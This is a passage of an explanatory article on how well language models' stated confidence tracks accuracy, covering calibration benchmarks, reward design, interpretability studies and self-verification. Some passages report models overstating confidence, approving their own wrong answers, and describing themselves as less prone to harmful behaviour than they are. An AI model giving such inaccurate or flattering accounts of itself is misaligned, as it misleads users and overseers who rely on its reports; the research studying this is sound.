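| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.208 |
| GPT-5 Standard | 76.6% | 0.117 | 0.179 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.213 | 0.212 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.247 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 tied for the lead, the first by answering more questions correctly and the second by gaining more from varying its confidence. The volunteer gained the most from varying confidence, but one person with a search engine doesn't represent people in general. Gemini 2.5 Pro would have done about as well by stating 69% every time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's stated confidence hurt its score, because it clustered near 25% or above 80% and had little to do with whether the answer was right. Flash-Lite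 was one of Google's most recent models in the test, so a newer model isn't necessarily better calibrated.

### Too sure on hard questions, not sure enough on easy ones

Overconfidence varies with difficulty. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They preregistered their analysis plan, though they later changed one of the scoring rules. Across six sets of questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. The models were overconfident on logic puzzles from law school admission tests, where they got 58.6% right, and underconfident on easier questions about science trivia and reading comprehension.

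These sets differ in many ways besides difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built one, called LifeEval, in which they could change the difficulty and little else. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person reached, and the model guesses the age at which the person died. It then states its confidence that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Researchers can compare this confidence with the actual probability, taken from US government life tables, instead of with whether a single guess was right.

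For the one-year margin, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, while the real chance was 9.6%. For the twenty-year margin, it averaged 80.5%, while the real chance was 92.0%. Their confidence rose with the real chance, but by too little. People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues explain it by treating confidence as a noisy signal of accuracy, so that it changes less with difficulty than accuracy does. On this explanation, a model can be overconfident on hard questions without having a general tendency to overstate its confidence.

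The effect was much weaker in the five models sold as reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. On LifeEval, their stated confidence averaged 53.5%, and their real chance of being right was 54.2%. For the six ordinary chat models, the figures were 66.5% and 52.8%. The correlation between stated confidence and real chance was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the others. But LifeEval is an unusually favourable test, because a model can judge how hard each question is from the width of the margin, and a question about an obscure legal citation gives no such indication of difficulty.

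### Newer models

For models released later in 2026, the evidence is more scattered. Results on easy trivia look good. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 questions and found ECEs of 0.048 and 0.029, with AUROCs of 0.937 and 0.956. But the models made only eight and nine mistakes, so the AUROCs are rough estimates.

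The result was very different on open mathematical problems. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra list conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of resolving. After they removed unclear and already settled cases, 87 remained. The model's average forecast was 61.7%, but it resolved only nine (10.3%). Its forecasts still ranked the problems better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.714. It solved four of the 17 problems it rated at 75% or higher, compared with five of the other 70. A mathematician could use these forecasts to decide which problems to try first, but would be wrong to expect success on most of them.

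The model made these forecasts before attempting the problems, so they don't measure how confident it would be in a finished proof. The selection also made overconfidence likely, because a model that errs in both directions and keeps only the problems it rates highly will keep more of those it has overrated. That could explain part of the gap, though probably not all 51 points.

*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (October 2026) reports another case in which a system's confidence helped separate right answers from wrong ones but was poorly calibrated. On specialist medical questions, a system called Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 and an ECE of 0.331. The study measured confidence as the probability the system gave to its chosen option, which may differ from what it would tell a user who asked how sure it was.

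Developers may report something close to calibration without measuring calibration itself. According to the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 declines to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5, and gives more right answers and more wrong ones. This comparison shows how willing the model is to answer, but not how often an answer marked "90%" is right.

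### How training moves the numbers

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer gets 0 whether the model marks it "99%" or "10%", and so does "I don't know". Training then encourages guessing and does nothing to make the model's stated confidence match how often it is right. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has made a similar complaint about benchmarks, and suggests penalising wrong answers but not admissions of ignorance.

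Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting a Brier penalty:

reward = y − (q − y)²

A right answer marked "90%" now earns 0.99, a wrong one marked "90%" loses 0.81, and a wrong one marked "10%" loses only 0.01. If an answer has a chance c of being right and the model states a confidence of q, the average reward is c² − (q − c)². For any answer, the reward is highest when the model states the honest number, q = c. The reward is then c², so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Giving an answer it knows to be wrong and marking it "0%" avoids a loss but earns 0.

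This would not hold under some other scoring rules. Damani and colleagues show that the logarithmic score, a common proper scoring rule, can reward a deliberate error more than an honest attempt because its penalties have no upper limit. For example, an answer with a 20% chance of being right, honestly marked "20%", would earn about −0.30 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer marked "0%" would earn 0.

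They tried both rewards on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
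| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

Rewarding correctness alone lowered the ECE on HotpotQA, but only because accuracy rose towards confidence that was already far too high. On the other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, calibration got worse. The middle row is what we would expect from a model that marked every answer "100%", since in both halves of the table the ECE equals the error rate and the AUROC is no better than chance. Such a model's stated confidence has a likelihood ratio of 1.

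The Brier penalty fixed calibration on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar questions, it halved the calibration error, but stated confidence was still off by about 21 points. Telling the correctness-only model to reason about its uncertainty, without retraining it, helped much less, lowering its expected calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.34.

The penalty doesn't always improve discrimination. When Wang and colleagues used the same reward on Qwen3-8B, a newer model, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not rise. They attribute this to how the model responded before the training. The three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than one response in twenty, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning strengthens or weakens what a model already tries, so it can hardly teach a model to use numbers it almost never produces.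 On a harder mathematics test, the trained model's accuracy was 39.1% lower than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower. Wang and colleagues improved both calibration and discrimination by first training the model on examples that covered the whole range of confidence.

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), a smaller experiment, also shows why examples of low confidence matter in training. The model, Gemma 3 4B, gave near-maximum confidence to almost every trivia answer. Cacioli first trained it only on questions it usually got right, and its AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51. After he added the questions it usually got wrong, its AUROC rose to 0.77, though its accuracy fell by 7.5 points. This second version was exploratory, not preregistered.

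The retrained model used almost only two numbers, "95%" and "5%". The answers it marked "95%" were right 77.1% of the time, and those marked "5%" were right 22.3% of the time. Both numbers are far off as literal probabilities, but "95%" is still useful evidence that an answer is right. The model gave it to about 78% of its right answers and 23% of its wrong ones, a likelihood ratio of about 3.4.

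### When the kind of question changes

A user who knows this record can read "95%" as 77%. If a model is calibrated, the user can take the number as it stands. Both readings hold only for questions like those in the test, because the relationship between the same model's confidence and accuracy can change with subject or difficulty.

A model's calibration can be much worse on one benchmark than on another. On ConfidenceBench, Claude Opus 4.6 had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 6.9 points and tended to be slightly underconfident. On *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, it answered 34.4% correctly and had a calibration error of 46 points, according to an encyclopedia entry on the exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had an ECE of 8.6 points on ConfidenceBench and a calibration error of 50 points on the exam. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the exam's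 measure squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them, which gives large gaps more weight, but this is unlikely to explain so big a difference.

Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that the exam's makers accepted questions for review only if several leading models had failed them. This favours questions that a model is likely to answer confidently but wrongly, which makes the exam a hard test of calibration. Mistakes in the answer key can also make models look more overconfident than they are, because a confident right answer may be marked wrong. The encyclopedia entry reports an outside estimate that around 30% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology answers could be incorrect. In Meyer and colleagues' trivia test, correcting the scoring and dropping one disputed question raised Claude Sonnet 5's measured accuracy from 88% to 92%.

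Calibration on the exam has improved since its first release, when models got less than 10% right with calibration errors above 80 points. The top model on Scale Labs' leaderboard gets 54.8% right with an error of 39. But models with nearly the same accuracy can differ widely in calibration. Of two models just below the top one, one gets 46.5% right with an error of 20, and the other gets 46.4% right with an error of 51.

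Users can't fix this by marking down everything a model tells them. Michael and colleagues' models were nine points too confident on average, but subtracting nine points from every confidence figure would have left them far too confident on the hardest LifeEval questions and even more underconfident on the easiest. The right correction depends on how hard the question is for the model, which a user who needs to ask usually doesn't know. Stated confidence also depends on how the user asks for it. When Meyer and colleagues kept the answers fixed and reworded the request for confidence without changing its meaning, the confidence in between 4% and 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. A user who acted only on answers above 80% would have treated those answers differently depending on the wording.

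## Where a model's stated confidence comes from

A chatbot that writes "I'm 90% sure" may be reporting an assessment of its answer, or it may be copying how people talk. Its training text is full of people saying such things, so it could produce the phrase just because it suits the conversation. Calibration studies can't distinguish the two, because even a copied phrase could appear more often with right answers, for example if people sound surer about easy subjects.

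Some evidence suggests that models partly copy their stated confidence from the language in their training data. *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces stated confidence back to the training examples that influenced it, separating examples about the same subject from those that merely express confidence. It concludes that models don't rely fully on the subject matter and partly "mimic linguistic markers of certainty". Larger models relied on the subject matter no more than smaller ones did. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) compares the confidence 30 models stated with the probabilities they computed internally. The two correlated more strongly on easier tasks, so the stated numbers weren't pure imitation. But prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised those numbers without strengthening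 the correlation.

### A rating that forms before anyone asks for it

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, looked inside the model to test whether it works out its confidence only when someone asks for it, or does so automatically as it finishes the answer and retrieves the result later.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words, word fragments or punctuation marks. For each token it computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. The activations at a token can draw only on that token and earlier ones. In the main experiments, Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, was given a trivia question, its own answer, a line break and then a request to rate its confidence. The request ended in a colon, after which the model wrote its rating. The line break came before any sign of the request, so if the activations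 there influenced the rating, the model must have made some assessment of its answer before it was asked for one.

The researchers interfered with the model in several ways.

1. They worked out how activations differed between answers with high and low ratings, and pushed the activations at the line break in one direction or the other. The rating rose or fell accordingly. The same push had no effect at the very next token.
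2. They replaced the answer's activations with averages from other trials, which sent confident ratings to the bottom of the scale. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone, in a single layer, brought back part of the confidence.
3. They moved the line-break activations from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, and the rating fell. The reverse swap raised it. Swaps between trials with similar ratings had no comparable effect, so the line break was carrying more than the content of the answer.
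4. They stopped the colon from drawing on the question and answer. This changed about 10% of ratings, no more than cutting it off from an irrelevant token did. With a shortened prompt, cutting it off from the line break changed about 21%.

These interventions show that the activations just after the answer help produce the rating. The effects also appeared in earlier layers at the line break than at the colon, as expected if the model stores the assessment first and retrieves it later. The researchers found much the same pattern in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model. But most of the effects were partial, and Kumaran and colleagues describe retrieval as the dominant route to a rating, not the only one.

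The contents of the stored assessment are less clear. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the model evaluates how well its answer fits the question, rather than only recording the probabilities it assigned to the answer's words. In Gemma, those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the line-break activations explained 38%. Interfering at the point where the model produces the first word of its answer also had no effect on stated confidence.

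The two percentages are correlations, however, and a signal that contains more information than the word probabilities may not contain more about whether an answer is right. The word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than stated confidence did, with an AUROC of 0.75 compared with 0.71. The researchers could also read information about correctness from tokens where interference changed nothing, so a model can contain information that doesn't affect the confidence it states.

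### Standing by an answer

*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), a later paper by the lead researcher, suggests that much of the rating reflects something other than correctness. Its experiment had two stages. In the first, a model answered a question and then, in a separate request, rated how likely the answer was to be right. In the second, it saw the question and its answer again and chose whether to commit, by showing the answer to an imaginary user, or abstain, by saying "I don't know". The first stage didn't mention this choice.

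The table shows how well two measures taken in the first stage predicted correctness and the later choice. The questions came from SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that Kumaran turned into multiple choice. The figures are AUROCs, so 0.5 is chance. "Answer probability" is the probability the model gave to its chosen option, adjusted for overconfidence.

| | Stated confidence: predicts right | Stated confidence: predicts choice | Answer probability: predicts right | Answer probability: predicts choice |
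|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4o | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Kumaran also tested four reasoning models: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen 3 with reasoning switched on. Across all the models, four sets of questions and prompt variations, stated confidence predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, by 0.16 on average. The gap was about as large in the reasoning models. For answer probability, the average gap was close to zero, although GPT-4o and Gemma 3 had clear gaps on SimpleQA.

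Stated confidence could be purely an estimate of the chance of being right, even if it predicts whether a model commits to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is correct. If a doctor estimates each patient's risk of a heart attack and admits everyone above 10%, the estimates will predict admissions perfectly but heart attacks only roughly, though they measure nothing but risk. A model that commits to an answer whenever its confidence is high enough would produce the same pattern.

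Kumaran removed from each rating the part that answer probability could predict. In the four models without reasoning, what remained still predicted the choice (a median AUROC of 0.64) but not correctness (0.49). Something unrelated to correctness therefore affects both the rating and the choice. Kumaran interprets it as a readiness to commit. But a persistent error in the model's estimate of correctness could produce the same result, because the model would rate an overestimated answer highly and then stand by it. Either way, that part of the rating doesn't help a user tell whether the answer is true.

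The activations just after the answer are consistent with this. In Gemma 4, they predicted the later choice with an AUROC of 0.94 and correctness with 0.66, before the model had seen any request to choose. To test whether this was more than a correlation, Kumaran took the direction in the activations that went with stated confidence, removed what it shared with the direction for answer probability, and shifted the activations along what remained while the model was choosing. Shifting them towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often, while shifting them towards high confidence had a smaller effect, perhaps because the model seldom abstained anyway. So in one model, something specific to stated confidence can influence whether it answers or abstains. This doesn't show that writing "90%" makes a model stand by its answer, and Kumaran doesn't claim that it does.

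A model's commitment to an answer is still some evidence that the answer is right, since every model abstained more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones. On the SimpleQA questions, GPT-4o committed to 34.9% of its right answers and 15.4% of its wrong ones. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3, so learning that GPT-4o had committed to an answer would raise the chance that it is right from 64% to 80%. Gemma 4 committed to 85.9% of its right answers and 83.1% of its wrong ones, a ratio of 1.03, which would raise the chance only from 57.8% to 58.6%.

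Some newer models do better, at least on easy questions. Meyer and colleagues found that stated confidence picked out most of the mistakes Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash made on trivia. They also had the models answer each question three more times. Agreement among the answers was a much weaker guide to correctness, with AUROCs of 0.765 and 0.790, so the stated numbers reflected more than a tendency to keep giving the same answer. On 100 claims from biographies, though, confidence was only modestly higher for claims that the evidence supported than for those it contradicted.

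### Accuracy and confidence inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026) argue in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* that models hold better information about their accuracy than their stated confidence conveys. They studied three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using probes, which are simple statistical predictors trained on the models' activations. In Qwen2.5-7B, one direction in the activations tracked how often the model got a question right over repeated attempts, with a correlation of 0.80, while a different direction tracked the confidence it stated. The cosine between the two directions was below 0.04, where 1 means they are identical and 0 means they are at right angles.

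A cosine near zero is weaker evidence that the two signals are separate than it looks, because random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly at right angles. Miao and Ungar also compared sets of ten directions for accuracy and for confidence, and found them about as far apart as random sets. This strengthens the case for separate signals, but the evidence is still correlational. The accuracy probe was trained on an answer key, which a model doesn't have when a user asks whether it is sure.

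Pushing Mistral 7B along a confidence direction raised its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 23% to 99%. The model was only rating its chances before attempting the problems, so its ability to solve them did not change. Using the accuracy probe to decide how far to push on each question brought stated confidence much closer to the models' actual success rates. Confidence stated after the model has produced an answer may work differently.

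Other results suggest that models don't always have much hidden knowledge to express. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), a probe predicted correctness from activations just before the answer with an AUROC of only 0.59, while calibrated answer probability reached 0.62. The activations also contained no additional information about correctness that helped predict when the model would abstain. A more faithful report of that model's internal state would not have been much more useful to a user.

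Zhao, He and colleagues (*Wired for Overconfidence*, 2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its confidence when it is wrong, using small versions of Qwen and Llama with 3 billion parameters each. After a model gave a wrong answer, but before it rated that answer, they replaced it in the conversation with the right one and changed nothing else. They concentrated on cases where the swap made a confident rating fall sharply, and traced the change to a small set of components, mostly in the middle and later layers.

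A control experiment on Qwen by Zhao and colleagues suggests that these components respond to the model's own answer, whether or not it is true. Asked for Henry Feilden's occupation, the model said "architect". The researchers tried replacing this with the right answer, "politician", a plausible wrong answer, "priest", or an irrelevant phrase, "board game". Across many such questions, plausible wrong answers and irrelevant phrases lowered the internal signal of confidence about as much as right answers did.

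Zhao and colleagues then weakened or overwrote ten of these components, which greatly reduced overconfidence on two of the three sets of questions. Overwriting them in Llama cut the expected calibration error on one set from 0.570 to 0.018. So the components contribute to the overconfidence. But a low calibration error doesn't show that Llama's confidence became a better guide to which answers were wrong.

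### Commitment as a kind of assurance

Kumaran's result gives the assurance view some support, because a model's high rating predicts, to some extent, that it will stand by its answer. Whether it does so can also depend on what the user needs, much as Serena's assurance about the leftovers depended on Henrik's standard. GPT-4o abstained on 72% of the SimpleQA questions when the prompt warned that it was "better to be safe than sorry", and on 35% without the warning.

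The resemblance is too weak to give a user the warrant described by the assurance view. The models would not have been held accountable for misleading the imaginary user. Moran and Hinchman also require the speaker to be reliable, and a model can be ready to commit without being reliable. Gemma 4 committed to its wrong answers almost as often as to its right ones, so on the evidential view, even a firm commitment from it gives almost no reason to believe the answer.

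Another problem with treating a report of commitment as an assurance is that it may add little to the answer itself. Kumaran made the models answer first and offered them the option of "I don't know" afterwards. A chatbot in ordinary use usually has that option from the start, so giving an answer already shows some commitment. If "I'm sure" mostly means that the model would give this answer to a user, the user has largely learned that from the answer. A low rating would be more informative, because it would suggest that the model might have withheld the answer if offered the choice.

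### What models say about themselves in general

Chatbots also vouch for their answers by describing their own habits, as in "I don't make up citations". Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested whether these descriptions are about the model that gives them. They used nine evaluations to measure how often models behaved in certain ways, such as giving up a right answer when a user objected. They then asked each model to predict its own rates in different situations.

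The models' predictions about their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.04 with what they did. Showing a model the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. Asking the same model about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well, at 0.28, and averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. The models seemed to draw on a general picture of how AI assistants behave. They also gave lower estimates of harmful behaviour when asked about themselves, and the difference was about 15 percentage points when they had only a description of the situation. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro showed no clear improvement over smaller models, though the results don't rule out a small one.

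These are correlations, and none of the evaluations measured invented citations. They also concern habits across many situations, not confidence in a single answer. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model's activations can represent something about its current answer, but that no single run contains a record of how the model usually behaves. If so, "I'm 90% sure this case exists" could draw on an assessment of that answer, as Kumaran and colleagues found. "I don't make up citations" isn't based on such an assessment, so a user would learn more from a test of how often the model invents cases.

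## Whether a second look at its own answer adds information

In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein discusses someone who tries to confirm a remembered train time by picturing the timetable. If the picture comes from the same memory, it can't show that the memory is right. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* quotes his reason, that "justification consists in appealing to something independent". Wittgenstein compares this to buying more copies of the same newspaper to find out whether a story is true, since the copies would agree even if the story were false.

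A user who asks a chatbot to check its own answer may get no new information. In this practice, which researchers call self-verification, a model answers a question and then judges whether its answer is correct, without a search engine or other outside help. By the likelihood-ratio rule, the verdict is informative only if the model is more likely to approve a right answer than a wrong one.

### Sources that certify themselves

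Thomas Reid thought that using reason to prove reason reliable was as useless as asking a man whether he is honest, since honest men and liars both say yes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* uses the comparison to introduce a subtler problem, which William Alston named epistemic circularity.

Suppose I try to show that my eyesight is reliable by listing many things I have seen and noting that each was as it looked. Alston agrees that a good track record is strong evidence of reliability. But I can confirm the entries only by looking again, so I have to trust my eyes to compile the record. The argument isn't circular in the ordinary sense, because "my eyesight is reliable" is not one of its premises. Alston even allows that it can justify its conclusion, provided that eyesight is in fact reliable. He objects that it doesn't help anyone tell good sources from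 bad ones, since a crystal-ball gazer could compile an equally good record by consulting the ball again.

Jonathan Vogel describes a driver, Roxanne, who believes whatever her gas gauge indicates without knowing whether it is reliable. Each time she looks at it, she records what it reads and how full the tank is, but she takes the second figure from the gauge too. After many entries without a mismatch, she concludes that the gauge is reliable. Vogel calls this bootstrapping. In his example the gauge is in fact reliable and every entry is true, yet it seems wrong to say that Roxanne has learned anything about the gauge, because a broken one would also have produced a record with no mismatches.

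Stewart Cohen argues that if a theory lets people learn from a source before they know it is reliable, it makes knowledge of the source's reliability too easy to get. But if they must know this first, they need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and eventually they run out. Philosophers disagree about how to solve this problem, which is worst for sources we can't do without, such as perception and memory. Roxanne could check her fuel gauge by filling the tank and seeing how much it takes, and a chatbot user can usually check an answer against another source too.

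The encyclopedia adds that even if a circular argument can support a belief nobody has questioned, it can't restore trust in a source we have some reason to think unreliable, because that reason counts equally against every premise the source supplied.

A model that judges its own answer performs a new computation, which may come out differently from the first. This can't happen in Roxanne's record, because she copies both figures from one reading.

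### When checking is easier than solving

Some answers are easier to check than to find. As Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Verification Mirage*, an equation can take several steps to solve, while checking a proposed solution only takes substitution. Suppose a model has to find a whole number x for which x³ + x = 130, and answers 6. Substituting 6 gives 222, so any model that can multiply can catch the mistake. It doesn't need an independent source, because the check uses different, easier steps in which the original slip has no particular reason to recur.

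This is a good reply to the newspaper comparison, but only for some mistakes. A model that gives Istanbul as the capital of Turkey can't check that answer by substituting it back, and whatever led the model to the answer will probably make the answer look correct the second time.

Kadavath and colleagues introduced an influential way to measure a model's second look in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). The model sees a question and its own proposed answer, and a prompt asks whether the answer is true or false. Researchers don't wait for it to write a reply. They read the probability it gives to "True" as the next word, and call this P(True). If t and f are the model's raw scores for "True" and "False", then

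P(True) = eᵗ / (eᵗ + eᶠ)

P(True) is more informative than a written verdict, since a model will usually write "True" whether its P(True) is 55% or 99%. According to *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (Phalod, 2026), Kadavath and colleagues showed that P(True) can sometimes be a useful signal, but left open whether it is more useful than what researchers can already read from the first answer.

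Phalod tested that with five small open models and two sets of multiple-choice questions. ARC-Challenge has difficult science questions, and TruthfulQA has questions that tempt people into common misconceptions. He compared P(True) with two measures of the probability the model originally gave its chosen option. One averages over the option's tokens and the other sums over them. The table gives AUROCs, where 0.5 is chance.

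| | Science: first pass, average | Science: first pass, total | Science: second look | Misconceptions: first pass, average | Misconceptions: first pass, total | Misconceptions: second look |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-7B | 0.555 | 0.753 | 0.886 | 0.593 | 0.742 | 0.667 |
| Phi-2 | 0.547 | 0.693 | 0.759 | 0.590 | 0.659 | 0.608 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 0.557 | 0.693 | 0.765 | 0.611 | 0.634 | 0.548 |
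| TinyLlama-1.1B | 0.484 | 0.537 | 0.525 | 0.562 | 0.503 | 0.363 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B | 0.511 | 0.533 | 0.463 | 0.614 | 0.578 | 0.494 |

The best result for self-verification here is on science questions, where it raised Qwen-7B's score from 0.555 to 0.886. But 0.555 is a low baseline, and the total probability reached 0.753 without a second look. The second look still seems to have added information, although the comparison with the total is slightly inexact because adding up the tokens sometimes selects a different answer. A user who wanted no more than 10% errors could have kept 46% of Qwen-7B's science answers with the second look, 33% with the total and under 1% with the average.

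On misconceptions, the total beat the second look for all five models. TinyLlama's 0.363 is worse than chance, so it tended to give higher P(True) to its wrong answers than to its right ones. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, which its developers trained to imitate a larger reasoning model, fell from 0.614 to 0.494. Phalod's method may have put it at a disadvantage, because the models only scored options and couldn't work through a problem in writing. It got 28% of the science questions right, close to guessing.

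Phalod suggests that a model may notice when its reasoning is fragile but miss a false statement that reads fluently. This is consistent with the difference between a slip and a misconception, although the two sets of questions also differ in other ways.

In *LUMOS*, Ye, Kim and colleagues (2026) separated questions by whether the answer was in the training data, using OLMo 2, a family of models whose complete training text is public. When the largest model judged its own answers about material it had trained on, it was right 84% of the time on academic topics and 80% on general ones. On news events after its release, it was right 55% and 53% of the time. They conclude that self-checks are reliable on trained content but not on other content.

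The first half of that conclusion is doubtful. The model answered 83% of the academic questions and 80% of the general ones correctly, so it would have scored about as well by approving every answer. It answered about 44% of the news questions correctly, so rejecting every answer would have scored about 56%. The smallest version's verdicts showed the opposite pattern. They were right 28% and 34% of the time on trained material and 61% and 66% of the time on news, close to what it would have scored by rejecting every answer. The verdict scores mostly reflect how often the answers were right and which verdict each model tended to give.

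### Second looks at medical images

Jin and colleagues tested self-verification on a task where checking an answer may be no easier than producing one. Using five public datasets, they asked six small open models questions about medical images, such as what a scan shows or where a finding is. Each model answered, then received the image, the question and its own answer in a new conversation and judged whether the answer was correct.

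The models accepted 71% of their wrong answers, and nearly half of all their verdicts were mistaken. In a later comparison, they accepted 73% of wrong answers and, judging from Jin and colleagues' averages, about 84% of right ones, a likelihood ratio of roughly 1.15. Their first answers were right about 41% of the time, so a model's approval would have raised the chance that its answer was right to about 45%.

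Some models may approve most answers, regardless of source. To separate this from a bias toward their own mistakes, Jin and colleagues had each of six models judge the wrong answers of all six, with the source hidden. They then adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. All six models were still more likely to accept their own errors, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. At those ratios, a model that accepted 60% of comparable errors by others would accept about 78% to 93% of its own.

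To find the cause, Jin and colleagues tested whether the models were ignoring the images. They replaced each image with a similar one from the same dataset, which should have made little difference if the models were ignoring them. After the change, the models repeated about 66% of their mistaken approvals and 70% of their correct ones. The images had some influence, but they didn't help the models tell right answers from wrong ones.

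Another possibility was that seeing the proposed answer had biased the models towards it. To test this, the researchers hid the wrong answers and had the models solve the questions again. In 79% of cases, the new answer matched the original error or was compatible with it. Solving a question twice is a popular way to check an answer, but these models mostly went wrong in the same way even when they could not see their earlier answers.

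Repeated checking also left most errors uncorrected. In another experiment, a model answered, judged its answer, and used the verdict as feedback for its next attempt, over five turns. Depending on the dataset, 67% to 96% of initially wrong answers ended up wrong but approved by the model, and only 1.5% to 5.9% ended up corrected. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%.

Medicine may be an unusually hard case. In a smaller comparison, models accepted wrong answers 22 to 34 percentage points more often on medical images than on general ones. The right answer often depends on a fine visual detail, such as which side a finding is on, and a model that misread the detail has to read it again to check its answer. Jin and colleagues treat the comparison as a reason to study medicine and don't take it as proof that medicine causes the problem. They also tested only small models, which may see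 fine detail poorly.

### Asking a narrower question

The same experiments suggest a way to improve the second look without a second source. Jin and colleagues' method, MirageCheck, asks about one observable difference instead of asking "is this correct?"

Suppose a model looks at a chest X-ray and answers that the patient has a collapsed lung. In a fresh conversation, without that answer, it might say instead that there is fluid around the lung. The two answers predict different images, because air beside the lung looks dark on an X-ray and fluid looks white. The model writes a neutral question asking whether the area is dark or white, then answers it from the image in another fresh conversation that mentions neither diagnosis. Finally, without the image, it decides which diagnosis the observation supports. The original answer stays approved only if the observation supports it.

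Across the five datasets, this cut the share of wrong answers accepted from 73% to 40%. It also cut the share of right answers accepted from about 84% to about 62%, so some of the improvement came from approving fewer answers overall. The likelihood ratio still rose from about 1.15 to 1.57, which means an approval would now raise the chance that an answer is right from 41% to 52%. In the five-turn experiment, accuracy stayed at about 41% instead of falling.

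This gain is modest, and on MedXpert-QA, one of the five datasets, the method separated right answers from wrong ones no better than the ordinary question did. The gain is interesting mainly because every step used the same model, so the models must have been able to get some information from the images that asking "is this correct?" had not brought out. When Jin and colleagues removed the step that finds the difference, on a subset of one dataset, the share of wrong answers accepted rose from 53% back to 72%. A second look can therefore add information if the model is asked something it wasn't asked the first time, though it can't correct a detail that the model misreads every time.

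### Whether models favour their own work

The odds ratios may arise because a model tends to rate an answer as plausible if it would have given that answer itself. This explanation is simpler than vanity, which fits poorly because the models in these experiments had no indication of which errors were their own. Earlier research found that models rate their own writing higher when they judge quality, a tendency called self-preference. If self-preference were general, models might also be less likely to accept corrections to their own work.

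Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, found no sign of self-preference in a task with clear rules. Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, wrote short texts under instructions such as "use only capital letters". A program identified drafts that broke an instruction and confirmed that a small edit would fix the fault without breaking anything else. The researchers then offered the edit to the model that had written the draft and to a different model.

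Over 85 drafts, the models that wrote them rejected 15.3% of the valid edits and the other models rejected 20.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 12.9 points lower for the author models to 2.7 points higher. Guey and Bougault caution that the experiment can't exclude effects smaller than about 13 points. The comparison also depends on how strict the other models happened to be, since their rejection rates ranged from 9% to 44%. When author models rejected an edit, they nearly always pointed to a flaw in it. One objected that the edit spoiled the rhyme scheme of a limerick, which the program couldn't detect.

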